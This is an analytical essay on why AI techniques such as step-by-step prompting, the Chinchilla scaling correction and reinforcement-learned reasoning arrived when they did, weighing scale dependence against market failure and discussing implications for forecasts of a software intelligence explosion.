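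Other users had similar ideas that year. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, lists posts from 17 July by the Twitter user kleptid, who also got GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another, like a program running a loop. Another user, blixt, had the model add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. In September 2020 Zach Robertson, then a young computer enthusiast, published a post on getting more out of GPT-3 by breaking problems into steps. Gwern records elsewhere that Andreas Stuhlmüller used the model to break forecasting questions into smaller ones.

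Most of these reports are anecdotes, and people tend to post their successes. A commenter in *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, wondered how many attempts it had taken to produce one impressive GPT-3 text. But Gwern's list also includes a 2020 notebook in which a user called Brockman reported 69 per cent on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and GPT-3 had done no better in OpenAI's paper. It is unclear how much of the gain came from written reasoning rather than other changes to the prompt.

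Trying the idea cost very little. Another MetaFilter commenter pointed out in August 2020 that the premium version of AI Dungeon gave access to GPT-3 for $10 a month, with a free first week. The wait was short by the strict test, since several people without the backing of a laboratory had found some form of step-by-step prompting within four months of GPT-3's announcement.

### Eighteen months from forum to paper

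Turning the trick into something AI laboratories used was the slow part. Robertson's post had been forgotten by the time somebody reminded its author of it years later.

Academic researchers also had earlier work to build on. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) traces the idea of having a model show its working to research on generating steps in ordinary language for arithmetic, beginning with Ling and colleagues in 2017, and to parallel work that wrote the steps in formal languages. Ling's team trained a network to write out its reasoning on algebra problems three years before GPT-3 existed. The idea is therefore older than the models that could carry it out well from a prompt, as the scale explanation predicts.

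Training a model to write steps is a different case from prompting it to do so. In the scratchpad experiments of November 2021, a model with 40 million parameters, far smaller than the largest GPT-2 of 2019, learned to do long addition by writing out the steps. If the idea is defined as training a model on worked steps, the delay after a suitable model appeared was at least two and a half years. Nobody lost much by this delay, because any calculator can do long addition.

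By 2021, researchers were exploring several closely related ideas. Besides the scratchpads, Gwern lists work that year on chaining prompts, teaching language models complex tasks by demonstration, and prompting them without examples. Wei and colleagues say several earlier lines of research inspired their chain-of-thought method, including work on natural-language explanations and program execution. They distinguish it from other researchers' practice of adding instructions to prompts, because a chain of thought adds to the model's output rather than its input.

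Two practical obstacles explain some of the delay. OpenAI kept a waiting list for direct access to GPT-3 until November 2021, and the fantasy game that offered indirect access was poorly suited to experiments. GSM8K, the set of school math problems where the gains looked most dramatic, appeared only in October 2021, three months before the paper. However, some researchers had access to GPT-3 much earlier, and older sets of word problems would have shown the effect.

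The idea spread quickly after publication. By the end of May 2022, other teams had trained a model on its own successful chains, taken the most common answer from several chains, split hard problems into easier ones, and replaced the worked examples with a single sentence. That last change mattered to ordinary users because the original method required somebody to write a new prompt for each kind of task, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. Gwern's list has 19 entries from 2021 and 38 from 2022, a clear increase, though it is one person's reading list and some entries are only loosely related. *The Prompt Report* (2024) catalogues later variants, such as having the model lay out its reasoning in a table or first answer a more general question.

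Developers also began to build step-by-step reasoning into the models. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) describes Galactica, a 2022 scientific language model whose output had a marked section for working, as a forerunner of o1-preview. The prompt then became much less useful. According to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Meincke and colleagues found that asking a reasoning model to think step by step brings minimal benefit, because it does so anyway.

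### Noam Brown's account

Outsiders could not train GPT-3 to reason with reinforcement learning, so this idea has no equivalent of the 4chan posts. The best evidence about its timing comes from people at OpenAI. Noam Brown, who shares credit for o1, the company's first reasoning model, gave a detailed account in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

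Brown thinks a pretrained model needs a certain level of capability before extra thinking helps, and that reasoning methods would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2. He said people had tried chain of thought on really small models and seen no real effect, though he had not measured where the benefit begins. He thinks this requirement partly explains why reasoning models appeared when they did, but he also said, "I think it could have happened earlier."

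Brown did not say how much earlier, but his story contains several causes of delay other than the base model. Before joining OpenAI, he had built programs for poker and for the negotiation game Diplomacy. In those games, letting a program think before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Language models still answered at once. Over a meal in late 2021, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that AGI was far off because it first required a general way for such models to reason, which he expected would take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that this was necessary but thought it might not be so hard. Brown, who had already seen the value of the idea, now says that his estimate of the difficulty was wrong.

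Brown learned later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for language models. Latent Space's hosts repeat a rumour that Sutskever ran a 2021 project, codenamed GPT-Zero, to explore test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman credits Sutskever and three colleagues with the initial ideas behind the company's reasoning breakthrough, but does not say when they had them.

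If the rumour is true, a leading laboratory tried the idea on models of GPT-3's generation and did not get a reasoning model, which looks like good evidence for a threshold. But Brown rejected the suggestion that Sutskever's attempt had failed, saying that the early work had some success and that later work built on it. When a host suggested that smarter base models and better data explained the eventual breakthrough, Brown answered that they were not the whole reason. He said progress came through repeated experiments, which became easier as models got faster and more capable. Many of his colleagues had also been pursuing a different goal. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to learn more from the same data, because they expected to run out of training data before they ran out of compute.

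By October or November 2023, Brown was convinced that the signs were conclusive, but OpenAI's staff still argued about how much compute to take from other projects. One researcher left for a competitor after the discovery but before OpenAI announced o1, and later told Brown that the models that became o1 had not seemed that big a deal. The researcher reconsidered after seeing colleagues at the competitor react to the announcement and change their whole research agenda.

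### Which model should start the clock?

The wait for reasoning models depends mainly on which base model would have been good enough. GPT-4 appears twice in the table below because OpenAI finished training it seven months before releasing it.

| Base model | Wait until Brown's conclusive signs, October 2023 | Wait until o1-preview, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 41 months | 52 months |
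| PaLM, April 2022 | 18 months | 29 months |
| GPT-4 when trained, August 2022 | 14 months | 25 months |
| GPT-4 when released, March 2023 | 7 months | 18 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | None: the signs came first | 4 months |

Latent Space's hosts favour the bottom of the table, suggesting as an untested hypothesis that nobody could have gone straight from GPT-3 to o1 and that OpenAI needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first. By Brown's dates, the discovery came about half a year before GPT-4o's release, so that model probably wasn't necessary, though an early internal version might have helped.

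Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could arguably have started earlier. It needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and the largest PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, could already solve more than half of the GSM8K problems with a chain of thought. Sixteen attempts at one of those problems would usually have included both right and wrong answers. Even GPT-3 could make some use of extra computation. In October 2021 OpenAI described a system built on GPT-3 that attempted a problem repeatedly and used a second model, trained to recognize mistakes, to choose among the attempts. According to the announcement in Gwern's list, the system scored 55 per cent on a sample of school problems, nearly twice as much as a fine-tuned GPT-3, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent. In 2022 DeepMind researchers published work on training models to solve word problems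 with feedback on their final answers or on each step.

None of this work matched o1. A model that succeeded at school arithmetic could not necessarily have learned competition mathematics, where even much later small models such as Llama-3.1-8B got almost nothing right before reinforcement learning. The idea would probably have had some effect on a model from 2022 or earlier, but GPT-4 may well have been the first model on which it would have made a product that people wanted. If so, the unexplained wait is between one and two years, and OpenAI spent almost half of it developing a method it already believed in.

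Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, its rivals developed them much faster than it had. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had it working within a few months. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after releasing the base model it was built on. These companies had been able to train good enough models for some time, so their delay came from not knowing that the method worked.

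### Secret dates and moving dates

Companies announce both models and methods late, and the two delays partly cancel. Suppose a company finishes a suitable model d₁ months before the public sees it, and gets an idea to work d₂ months before the public hears of that. If the real wait is W, the public dates give

W + d₂ − d₁.

For GPT-4, d₁ was 7 months and d₂ about 11, so the public wait of 18 months corresponds to a real wait of about 14. We can calculate this only because Brown happened to mention when he became convinced. For most ideas both delays are unknown, and a successful method that a laboratory keeps secret for good will never appear in the record. For example, someone at Google or OpenAI may have prompted a model step by step in 2020 without telling anyone.

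Finding an earlier record of use, like Robertson's forgotten post, shortens the measured wait, while an experiment showing that an older model would have been good enough lengthens it. Such experiments need careful interpretation because people get better at applying a method over time. A polished version from 2026 might work on a 2019 model on which the first crude version would have failed, and it would be unfair to blame researchers in 2019 for not using a version that took others seven years to refine.

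### Could ChatGPT have come in 2018?

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led the team behind ChatGPT. According to TeamDay's interview summary, *John Schulman*, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. He pointed to nanoGPT, a small training program written by one person that runs on a single machine.

The hardware supports a weaker version of the claim. Matching GPT-3's loss takes about 10²³ FLOP when compute is divided optimally between model size and training text. The V100, a chip available from 2017, can do at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30 per cent of that speed, a thousand V100s would need about a month. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost a little over $2 million, around 50 times the cost of GPT-2. A few people could have done the work, but only with a rich backer, and the resulting model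 would have matched GPT-3, not the better GPT-3.5.

"Hindsight" also includes the Chinchilla correction, a decade of small improvements to the network, the choice of training text and the recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that the newer recipes would have worked on the text of 2019. But a team that had to discover all of these things would have needed many more runs than one. The blogger dynomight adds that in 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost or how useful it would be, and says this uncertainty lifted around 2018. What a team could have done with full information is therefore poor evidence of what the market overlooked at the time.

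Schulman's other example, by contrast, is an idea that was tried before suitable models existed. Universe, an early OpenAI project, collected video games and web tasks to train one general agent by reinforcement learning. He considers the idea deeply correct but perhaps a decade too early, because the models of the time did not generalize.

ChatGPT's wait was shorter and is better documented. The model OpenAI used finished training in early 2022, less than a year before the release on 30 November, so the programmer Willison overstates the wait in *Open questions for AI engineering* when he describes ChatGPT as a chat window on a model that had existed for a couple of years. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of another interview with Schulman, mentions Google's earlier chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which people used for fun rather than for work such as rewriting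 code. OpenAI almost missed the opportunity too. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 in favour of specialized products, and returned to it in November after those failed to catch on with its own staff.

Experiments could settle more than recollections can. The most direct would apply a modern form of reinforcement learning to the original GPT-3, but OpenAI never released that model's parameters and has withdrawn it from service. The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a much smaller model. Meta's OPT-175B, which copied GPT-3's size and general design in 2022, would be a fair substitute for GPT-3, since researchers can obtain its parameters. If OPT learned to reason at length from only problems and an answer checker, that would be good reason to treat the 52-month wait in the first table as real. A failure would be harder to interpret,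 because either a weak model or badly chosen problems could cause it.

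## Normal sequencing or market failure?

Even an exact waiting time would not settle whether the field should have done better. Those who think nothing went wrong hold the view called normal sequencing, and their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The idea had little value below a certain scale.
2. Nobody could sensibly have reached that scale sooner.
3. Somebody found the idea soon after the field reached it.
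4. Therefore the field missed no easy gain.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and the well-known cases fail at different points.

### Whether a smaller gain was worth taking

The Chinchilla correction had almost no value at small scale, because the Kaplan rule wasted hardly any compute there. Multi-query attention also does little for small models, but Shazeer published it before anybody badly needed it, so there was no delay to explain.

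Ideas in other technologies have also arrived before the means to use them. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it discovered that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926 (Brian Potter, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, 2025). Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one from the materials of the time, so the 22-year delay does not look like a market failure.

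Compute can't explain why nobody built a Transformer before 2017. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer needed about seven times less compute than an LSTM even at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single graphics card from 2012 could perform in an afternoon. It may instead have had to wait for other ideas. Researchers began using attention for translation in 2014, and the Transformer also relies on shortcuts between layers (2015) and layer normalization (2016). That would still be normal sequencing, because the Transformer depended on ideas that were themselves recent. But those ideas needed little compute too, so this doesn't explain why they didn't appear a few years earlier.

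The evidence from step-by-step reasoning is mixed. Prompting small models for steps made them worse at school mathematics, but a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to write steps did four times as well with them as without. That gain was a good reason to try the same method on a large model, even though the small one still got four problems in five wrong and, as a defender of sequencing could point out, nobody would pay for it.

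Nobody has properly measured how much the value of reinforcement learning on checkable answers depends on scale. Forethought thinks a strong dependence is fairly likely but says the evidence is only suggestive. The main benefit of this training is probably that it carries over to tasks unlike those in the training set, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. The training also follows many choices about data and earlier training, which an experimenter would have to hold fixed.

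### Whether the scale could have come sooner

Companies chose when to build large models, whereas the sequencing argument treats their arrival date as given. Matching GPT-3's loss in 2018 would have cost a few million dollars, which several companies could easily have afforded, but some of them were badly organised for it. Latent Space's hosts recall an earlier guest, David Luan, explaining that Google Brain had divided its compute among its researchers, who could not pool their shares to make one large bet. Brown agreed, saying that OpenAI was not the biggest laboratory but ran like a startup, while the others ran more like universities and did many small experiments.

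On the other hand, a huge training run made sense only to someone who believed larger models would keep improving. Brown points out that this seems obvious now but did not then. The premise therefore holds for a cautious company in 2018 but not for one that had guessed correctly, much as one would expect with any large investment.

Could anyone have foreseen the threshold and prepared for it? According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, inventions are inevitable once their preconditions exist but unknowable in advance. Sutskever is a partial counterexample. When Brown joined OpenAI, he read internal documents recording Sutskever's thinking from 2021, 2022 and earlier, and was struck by how clearly they set out where the field was going and what it needed. But people could know that models would need to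 reason without knowing how to make them do it.

A laboratory could, however, have prepared without foresight by keeping a list of failed techniques that needed little compute and retesting them on every new model. Testing one prompt on 50 questions, at 1,200 tokens a question, takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a model of GPT-3's size. Testing a hundred prompts would have taken roughly 1/150,000 of the compute used to train the model. The list could have included writing out the steps, which Ling and colleagues had published on in 2017.

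### How soon is soon?

All these waits are short by the standards of most science. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* draws on several studies to estimate a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else will publish a given idea. If that chance stayed constant, the median wait would be 23 to 34 years. For ideas that everybody can see are important, Clancy tries 10 per cent a year, which gives a median wait of almost seven years. The paper on step-by-step prompting by Wei and colleagues came 20 months after GPT-3 was announced. For 20 months to be the median wait, the chance would have to be about 34 per cent a year.

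But the models AI researchers study change unusually fast. The compute used for notable models has historically grown about tenfold every 20 months. After 20 months, developers have moved on from the model that first made the idea possible, and most of what the idea could have added to that model is lost.

It seems fairer to ask how long the work takes people who already know it will succeed. OpenAI's rivals took a few months. Nobody could have expected OpenAI to be that quick, since finding something takes longer than copying it. Still, if GPT-4 was the first good enough model, a substantial part of the 14 months or more between it and reasoning models was spent looking for the right approach and doubting whether it would work.

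A delay also matters more if people are spending heavily in the meantime, which makes the 22 months between GPT-3 and the Chinchilla paper hard to call short. DeepMind trained Gopher during that period. By DeepMind's own later formula, Gopher used about four times as much compute as a better-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss.

### Three things people call market failure

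If one of the premises fails, the field did miss something, but people use "market failure" for at least three different kinds of miss.

In the simplest case, nobody has the idea. As far as the public record shows, that was true of the Chinchilla correction until DeepMind looked into it. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people search for them. The split between model size and training text was one of these, since a published rule appeared to have settled it. An economist would call this a market failure only if people had too little incentive to search.

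Somebody who has an idea may also be unable to profit from it, because many people can use the same knowledge at once and its discoverer often can't stop them. Economists call the benefit that goes to others a spillover, and they expect companies to do too little research because of it. Suppose an idea is worth V to everyone combined, its finder keeps a share s of that value, and the search costs k. The search is worthwhile overall if V > k, but a company will do it only if sV > k. If V is $100 million and s is 1 per cent, no company will spend more than $1 million looking, even though a $50 million search would be worthwhile for the field as a whole.

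The same formula suggests that spillovers do little to hold back ideas that are cheap to find. A search that costs $10,000 would be profitable even if the company kept only a thousandth of the $100 million. A company's own savings would have justified the search for the Chinchilla correction. On GPT-3 alone, the correction would have saved OpenAI about 17 times as much compute as finding the error might have taken, even if every rival had copied it the next day. Academic credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes first, also rewards ideas that nobody can sell, and is probably part of why Google's researchers published step-by-step prompting.

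Reasoning models are a better candidate for market failure, because OpenAI worked on them for years and its rivals needed only months to copy them. A company that expected to be copied that fast might have preferred to let another company go first. There is no evidence that any company reasoned this way, and OpenAI went ahead. Spillovers probably do more to discourage dull work, such as tuning old methods properly or reporting failures, because it helps everybody but earns the researcher very little.

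Finally, an organisation may ignore an idea that somebody has already had. Robertson's post on breaking problems into steps is an example, and so is the researcher who left OpenAI thinking that the early reasoning models were no big deal. Ignoring an idea can be sensible, because the gains from many promising tricks disappear after proper tuning, and OpenAI had less compute for risky experiments in 2023 than it has now. One company's misjudgment is not by itself a market failure, since a rival should profit by taking up the idea. But unless one was using it in secret, every laboratory overlooked step-by-step prompting for well over a year, though each could have checked it in an afternoon.

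### What independent discovery can show

When several people independently find the same thing at about the same time, it seems natural to say that it was ready to be found. Ogburn and Thomas based their case on a list of 148 such inventions. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected more than 260 "multiples". Merton (1963) remarked that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the phenomenon. The legal scholar Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* and says that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies independently and nearly simultaneously.

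Lists of examples show only that multiple discovery happens, so others have tried to measure how often. Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable version or made a serious attempt, and in 72 of these more than one had succeeded or come close. Clancy's figure for ordinary research papers is only 2 to 3 per cent. The best data come from structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a confidential database before publishing. There, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Papers on those proteins received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, so important problems seem to attract more people. Potter probably found a much higher rate because he chose famous inventions.

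Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiple discoveries of the same idea among 12,564 influential papers by grouping those that had displaced the same earlier work in later citations. Merton's model implies that the number of finders per idea follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if finders arrived independently at a constant average rate. The data had a much longer tail, in which a few ideas had many finders. The method is loose, since two papers can replace the same predecessor with different ideas. Li and colleagues conclude only that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, and say that funding and infrastructure affect when they happen, which is the issue for late ideas in AI.

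When several people independently find an idea at about the same time, that is good evidence that discovery had become easy or popular by then, but not of how long the idea had been within reach. If independent finders turn up at random, on average one every ten years, the chance that a second follows within six months of the first is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. At an average of four a year, the chance is 86 per cent. Three botanists published Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, but the laws had been within reach for at least 35 years, since Mendel had worked them out by 1865 with pea plants and simple arithmetic.

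Step-by-step prompting looks like a multiple discovery. Several people used some form of it within four months of GPT-3's announcement, although some of them may have read each other's posts. The obvious explanation for the cluster is that the model was new. The rush of reasoning models after o1 is different because the rivals already knew that OpenAI had succeeded. Potter tried to exclude such cases, like that of Thomas Hancock, who began work on vulcanization only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Only one team is known to have found the Chinchilla correction, which fits the suggestion that hardly anybody was looking for it.

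### Two schools of thought

Steven Byrnes describes the wider disagreement behind these cases in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One school holds that when people try to do something in machine learning, they very quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a great many improvements that will take many thousands of person-years to find and will together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

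Byrnes mostly agrees with the first school. His best evidence is how little the core learning algorithm has improved since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He puts all the other improvements at probably less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year, after readers persuaded him to raise an earlier guess of three- to fivefold. Christiano made a bolder version of the claim in 2018, which, if right, would mean that good ideas were never scarce. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the software tools, hardware and data of 2017, could get close to the state of the art within three years.

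The second school can point to large differences between developers. A reader of Byrnes's essay compared scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and found that Gopher matched two open families of models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher was two years older and used the wasteful Kaplan split, and nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously accounted for its lead. Byrnes suggested that the training text might, since DeepMind had about 2.1 terabytes of books and the open projects had about 100 gigabytes, but nobody has tested this. If the text does explain the lead, DeepMind's advantage was data it owned rather than an idea that others had missed.

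In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. He said that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often worth 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Byrnes thinks this implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold in seven years, which he can't believe, and suspects that Amodei counts some hardware growth twice. He also admits that he feels odd correcting Amodei, since he has never trained a language model himself.

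The clearest example of discoveries that were possible but not made comes from mathematics. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. After it ended, Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stumped by a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The Americans had put less effort into those subfields, though neither side had lacked equipment.

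For AI, the answer depends largely on how one classifies reasoning. Byrnes does not count it as a gain in efficiency, so it may fall outside the first school's claim. A reader objected that it is one, because a small model that reasons can match a larger one that doesn't. The tests of 2022 support the reader. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved more GSM8K problems with worked steps in the prompt than the 540-billion-parameter version, almost nine times as large, did when it answered directly. The first school seems right about methods people are already working on, and the second about things hardly anybody has thought of trying.

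### Can any delay count against sequencing?

One objection to the sequencing explanation is that it can fit any date after the fact. If an idea appears in 2022, a defender can say its preconditions must have been complete by then, and could have said the same about 2025 if it had appeared that year. The theory of multiple discovery has the same weakness. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". Even if only one person ever makes a discovery, the theory can still hold that somebody else would have made it later. The market failure explanation is just as hard to disprove, because its defenders can call any late idea an oversight.

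To avoid this, a defender of sequencing has to identify the missing precondition without relying on the date of discovery, and then predict what should follow from it. Sequencing makes some predictions that could turn out false.

The most direct prediction of the sequencing account is that new methods should mostly fail on old models. To test this fairly, researchers could take the ten cheap methods that developers found most useful in a given year, rather than only ideas known for arriving late, and apply them to models from two years earlier. If half the methods gave large gains, sequencing would be wrong as a general account, even if it explained a few cases well.

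Sequencing also predicts that ideas with low thresholds will appear long before ideas with high ones, but scratchpads and step-by-step prompting are a counterexample. In the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, step-by-step prompting on mathematics problems needed a model with about 1,500 times as much training compute as scratchpads for addition. Training compute has historically taken about five years to grow that much, yet the two papers came out two months apart. Scratchpads must have been late for some other reason, most likely that few researchers cared whether a language model could do long addition.

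If scale is the whole explanation, waits should also be short when few people have access to a suitable model. If waits shrink as access widens, some of the earlier delay probably arose because too few people were searching. Writing predictions down beforehand is the best protection against hindsight. Researchers could list methods that fail on current models, state the step accuracy or success rate at which each should start to work, and record how soon after that point people begin to use it.

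### The verdict on each case

| Idea | Does scale explain the delay? | What else does? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Hardly, since it already helped at budgets available in 2012 | It combined several recent ideas |
| Multi-query attention (2019) | It explains the late use; the discovery was early | Nothing more is needed |
| Scratchpads for addition (2021) | No | Few people had a use for them |
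| Step-by-step prompting (first used in 2020, published in 2022) | Yes, until GPT-3 | Laboratories overlooked what hobbyists had found |
| Chinchilla correction (2022) | Yes, until about 2020 | Developers trusted a published rule and did not test it |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement (2024) | Probably, until 2022 or 2023 | Search, doubt and competition for compute |

The Chinchilla correction is the strongest case of a missed gain. The companies concerned had the money to find it and good reason to want it, and they would have recovered the cost of the search on a single training run. Step-by-step prompting had already been discovered but was overlooked, and the loss was smaller because few products depended on GPT-3's ability to do mathematics in 2021.

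Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the hardest case to judge. If GPT-4 was the first model good enough to make it worthwhile, OpenAI had convincing results about 14 months after it finished training that model, which is reasonable for a method that nobody had shown to work at that scale. If GPT-3 would have been enough, the field missed about three years of a very large gain. The poor results on GPT-J and DeepSeek's first small models make the first case more likely, though those models were much smaller than GPT-3. Even then, the delay is harder to justify for OpenAI's rivals, because several of them had suitable models in 2023 and waited for OpenAI to go first.

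## What dependence on scale implies for sudden jumps

A field can find every idea promptly and still progress in jumps. Normal sequencing is a claim about the order in which models and methods arrive, so it doesn't limit the size of each step.

### One method, two histories

Suppose a new method begins to save compute once training runs pass a certain size, and the factor by which it cuts compute doubles with every further tenfold increase in scale, roughly as the Transformer's did. If compute grows tenfold every 20 months, as it has historically, the method makes growth of about fourfold a year equivalent to about sixfold. Developers who adopt it as soon as it helps will see faster progress but no jump. If they discover it 40 months late, they get a fourfold gain at once, equal to about a year's growth in compute.

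A method with a sharp threshold can produce a much bigger jump. In the invented example below, a company releases a better model every year and tests it on problems that take eight steps. As in the step-accuracy model, a model that writes out its steps solves a problem with probability s⁸, where s is the accuracy of each step.

| Year | Step accuracy | Direct answer (% correct) | Written steps (% correct) |
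|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 9 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 13 | 66 |

If people know from the start that written steps can help, the best score follows the last column, and its largest rise in any year is 26 points. If nobody thinks of the method until just after the fourth model comes out, the best score from the same models rises slowly to 9 per cent and then jumps by 34 points in a day.

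However, a jump doesn't prove that anyone adopted the method late. If the company skips its third model, the score goes from 6 to 43 per cent in one release, even though everyone used the method as soon as it worked.

Step-by-step prompting produced a sudden gain, more than tripling the largest PaLM's score on school mathematics with no change to the model. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning also greatly improved what models of an existing scale could do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

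Yet overall progress seems to have sped up when reasoning models arrived, rather than jumped. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The gain probably came gradually because OpenAI released several reasoning models between GPT-4o and o3, and because an index of many tests smooths out a jump in any one test.

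Progress may also have sped up at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist asks whether the cause could simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The data are sparse, but if this is right, a company's progress can accelerate sharply just because it has caught up with an idea already in use elsewhere.

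### A fixed pool of ideas or a growing one

Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms contrasts two pictures of research. In the first, researchers draw improvements from a fixed pool. More compute lets them run more experiments, but larger experiments don't make good ideas easier to find. An idea that cuts compute threefold today would still do so if found two years later.

In the other picture, each increase in compute makes a new pool of ideas available. These ideas become easier to recognise as experiments grow, and one that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain later. If this picture is right, past progress in algorithms would have been much slower had compute stayed the same.

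Forethought uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much slower algorithmic progress would have been if compute had not grown. As compute grew, the amount of compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same algorithms would have halved it about every 13 months. The 13-month figure would be different at another fixed level of compute.

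Even the 13-month figure may make progress look too steady, because nearly all the progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP comes from the switch to the Transformer. Mixture of experts and the smaller changes together contribute only about a 2.7-fold gain over eight years, or one halving every five and a half years. At fixed compute, the record would therefore show one very large gain and otherwise very slow progress. Growth in compute smoothed the curve by spreading the Transformer's benefit over the following years. Research with fixed compute might therefore be more uneven as well as slower.

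Forethought thinks scale dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion, the scenario in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly speed up progress without more hardware. If algorithms improved more slowly at constant compute in the past, we should expect the same in the future. But if different algorithms become useful at each level of compute, past progress is a poor guide to progress at levels nobody has reached. An explosion that began after training runs had grown to 10³² FLOP might use many algorithms that were useless at 10²⁷.

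The argument for a slowdown rests on at least some measurements, while the argument for an explosion mostly removes a reason to doubt one. There could still turn out to be very few ideas that only become available at larger scale. Forethought offers two analogies for expecting many, though neither gives a rate of progress. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can, and organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten.

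### Would compute limit an explosion?

Josephson estimates that ideas that depend on compute have supplied perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain from algorithms. On that account, an intelligence explosion would need AI systems to keep finding more of these ideas, which are hard to find and verify without large experiments. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on more powerful H100s. Josephson argues that this doesn't show that clever researchers can do without hardware, because the ideas that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

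The argument covers only part of AI research, because Josephson and colleagues left out post-training and treated data as fixed. The 99 per cent figure therefore excludes reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which Forethought considers probably the biggest single leap of recent years.

Besides arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, Tom Davidson has replied that scale dependence distorts forecasts less than people think. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that it counts against an explosion but expects the effect to be small. Many models of the scenario depend on one number:

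r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

Software progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement more than makes up for the next one being harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1. An idea whose benefit has grown along with compute makes the numerator of r too large, because compute would hardly grow during a software explosion.

Davidson argues that the size of this error depends on how much compute grew between the two sets of algorithms being compared. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should also use its 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the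 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold in the year. The ratio of 3.3 to 2.5 in the invented numbers is realistic, since it is close to the factor of about 1.4 by which a threefold increase in compute raises the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in the fits of Gundlach and colleagues. The algorithms of both years include the Transformer, so the comparison doesn't include its growing benefit in the gains from new research.

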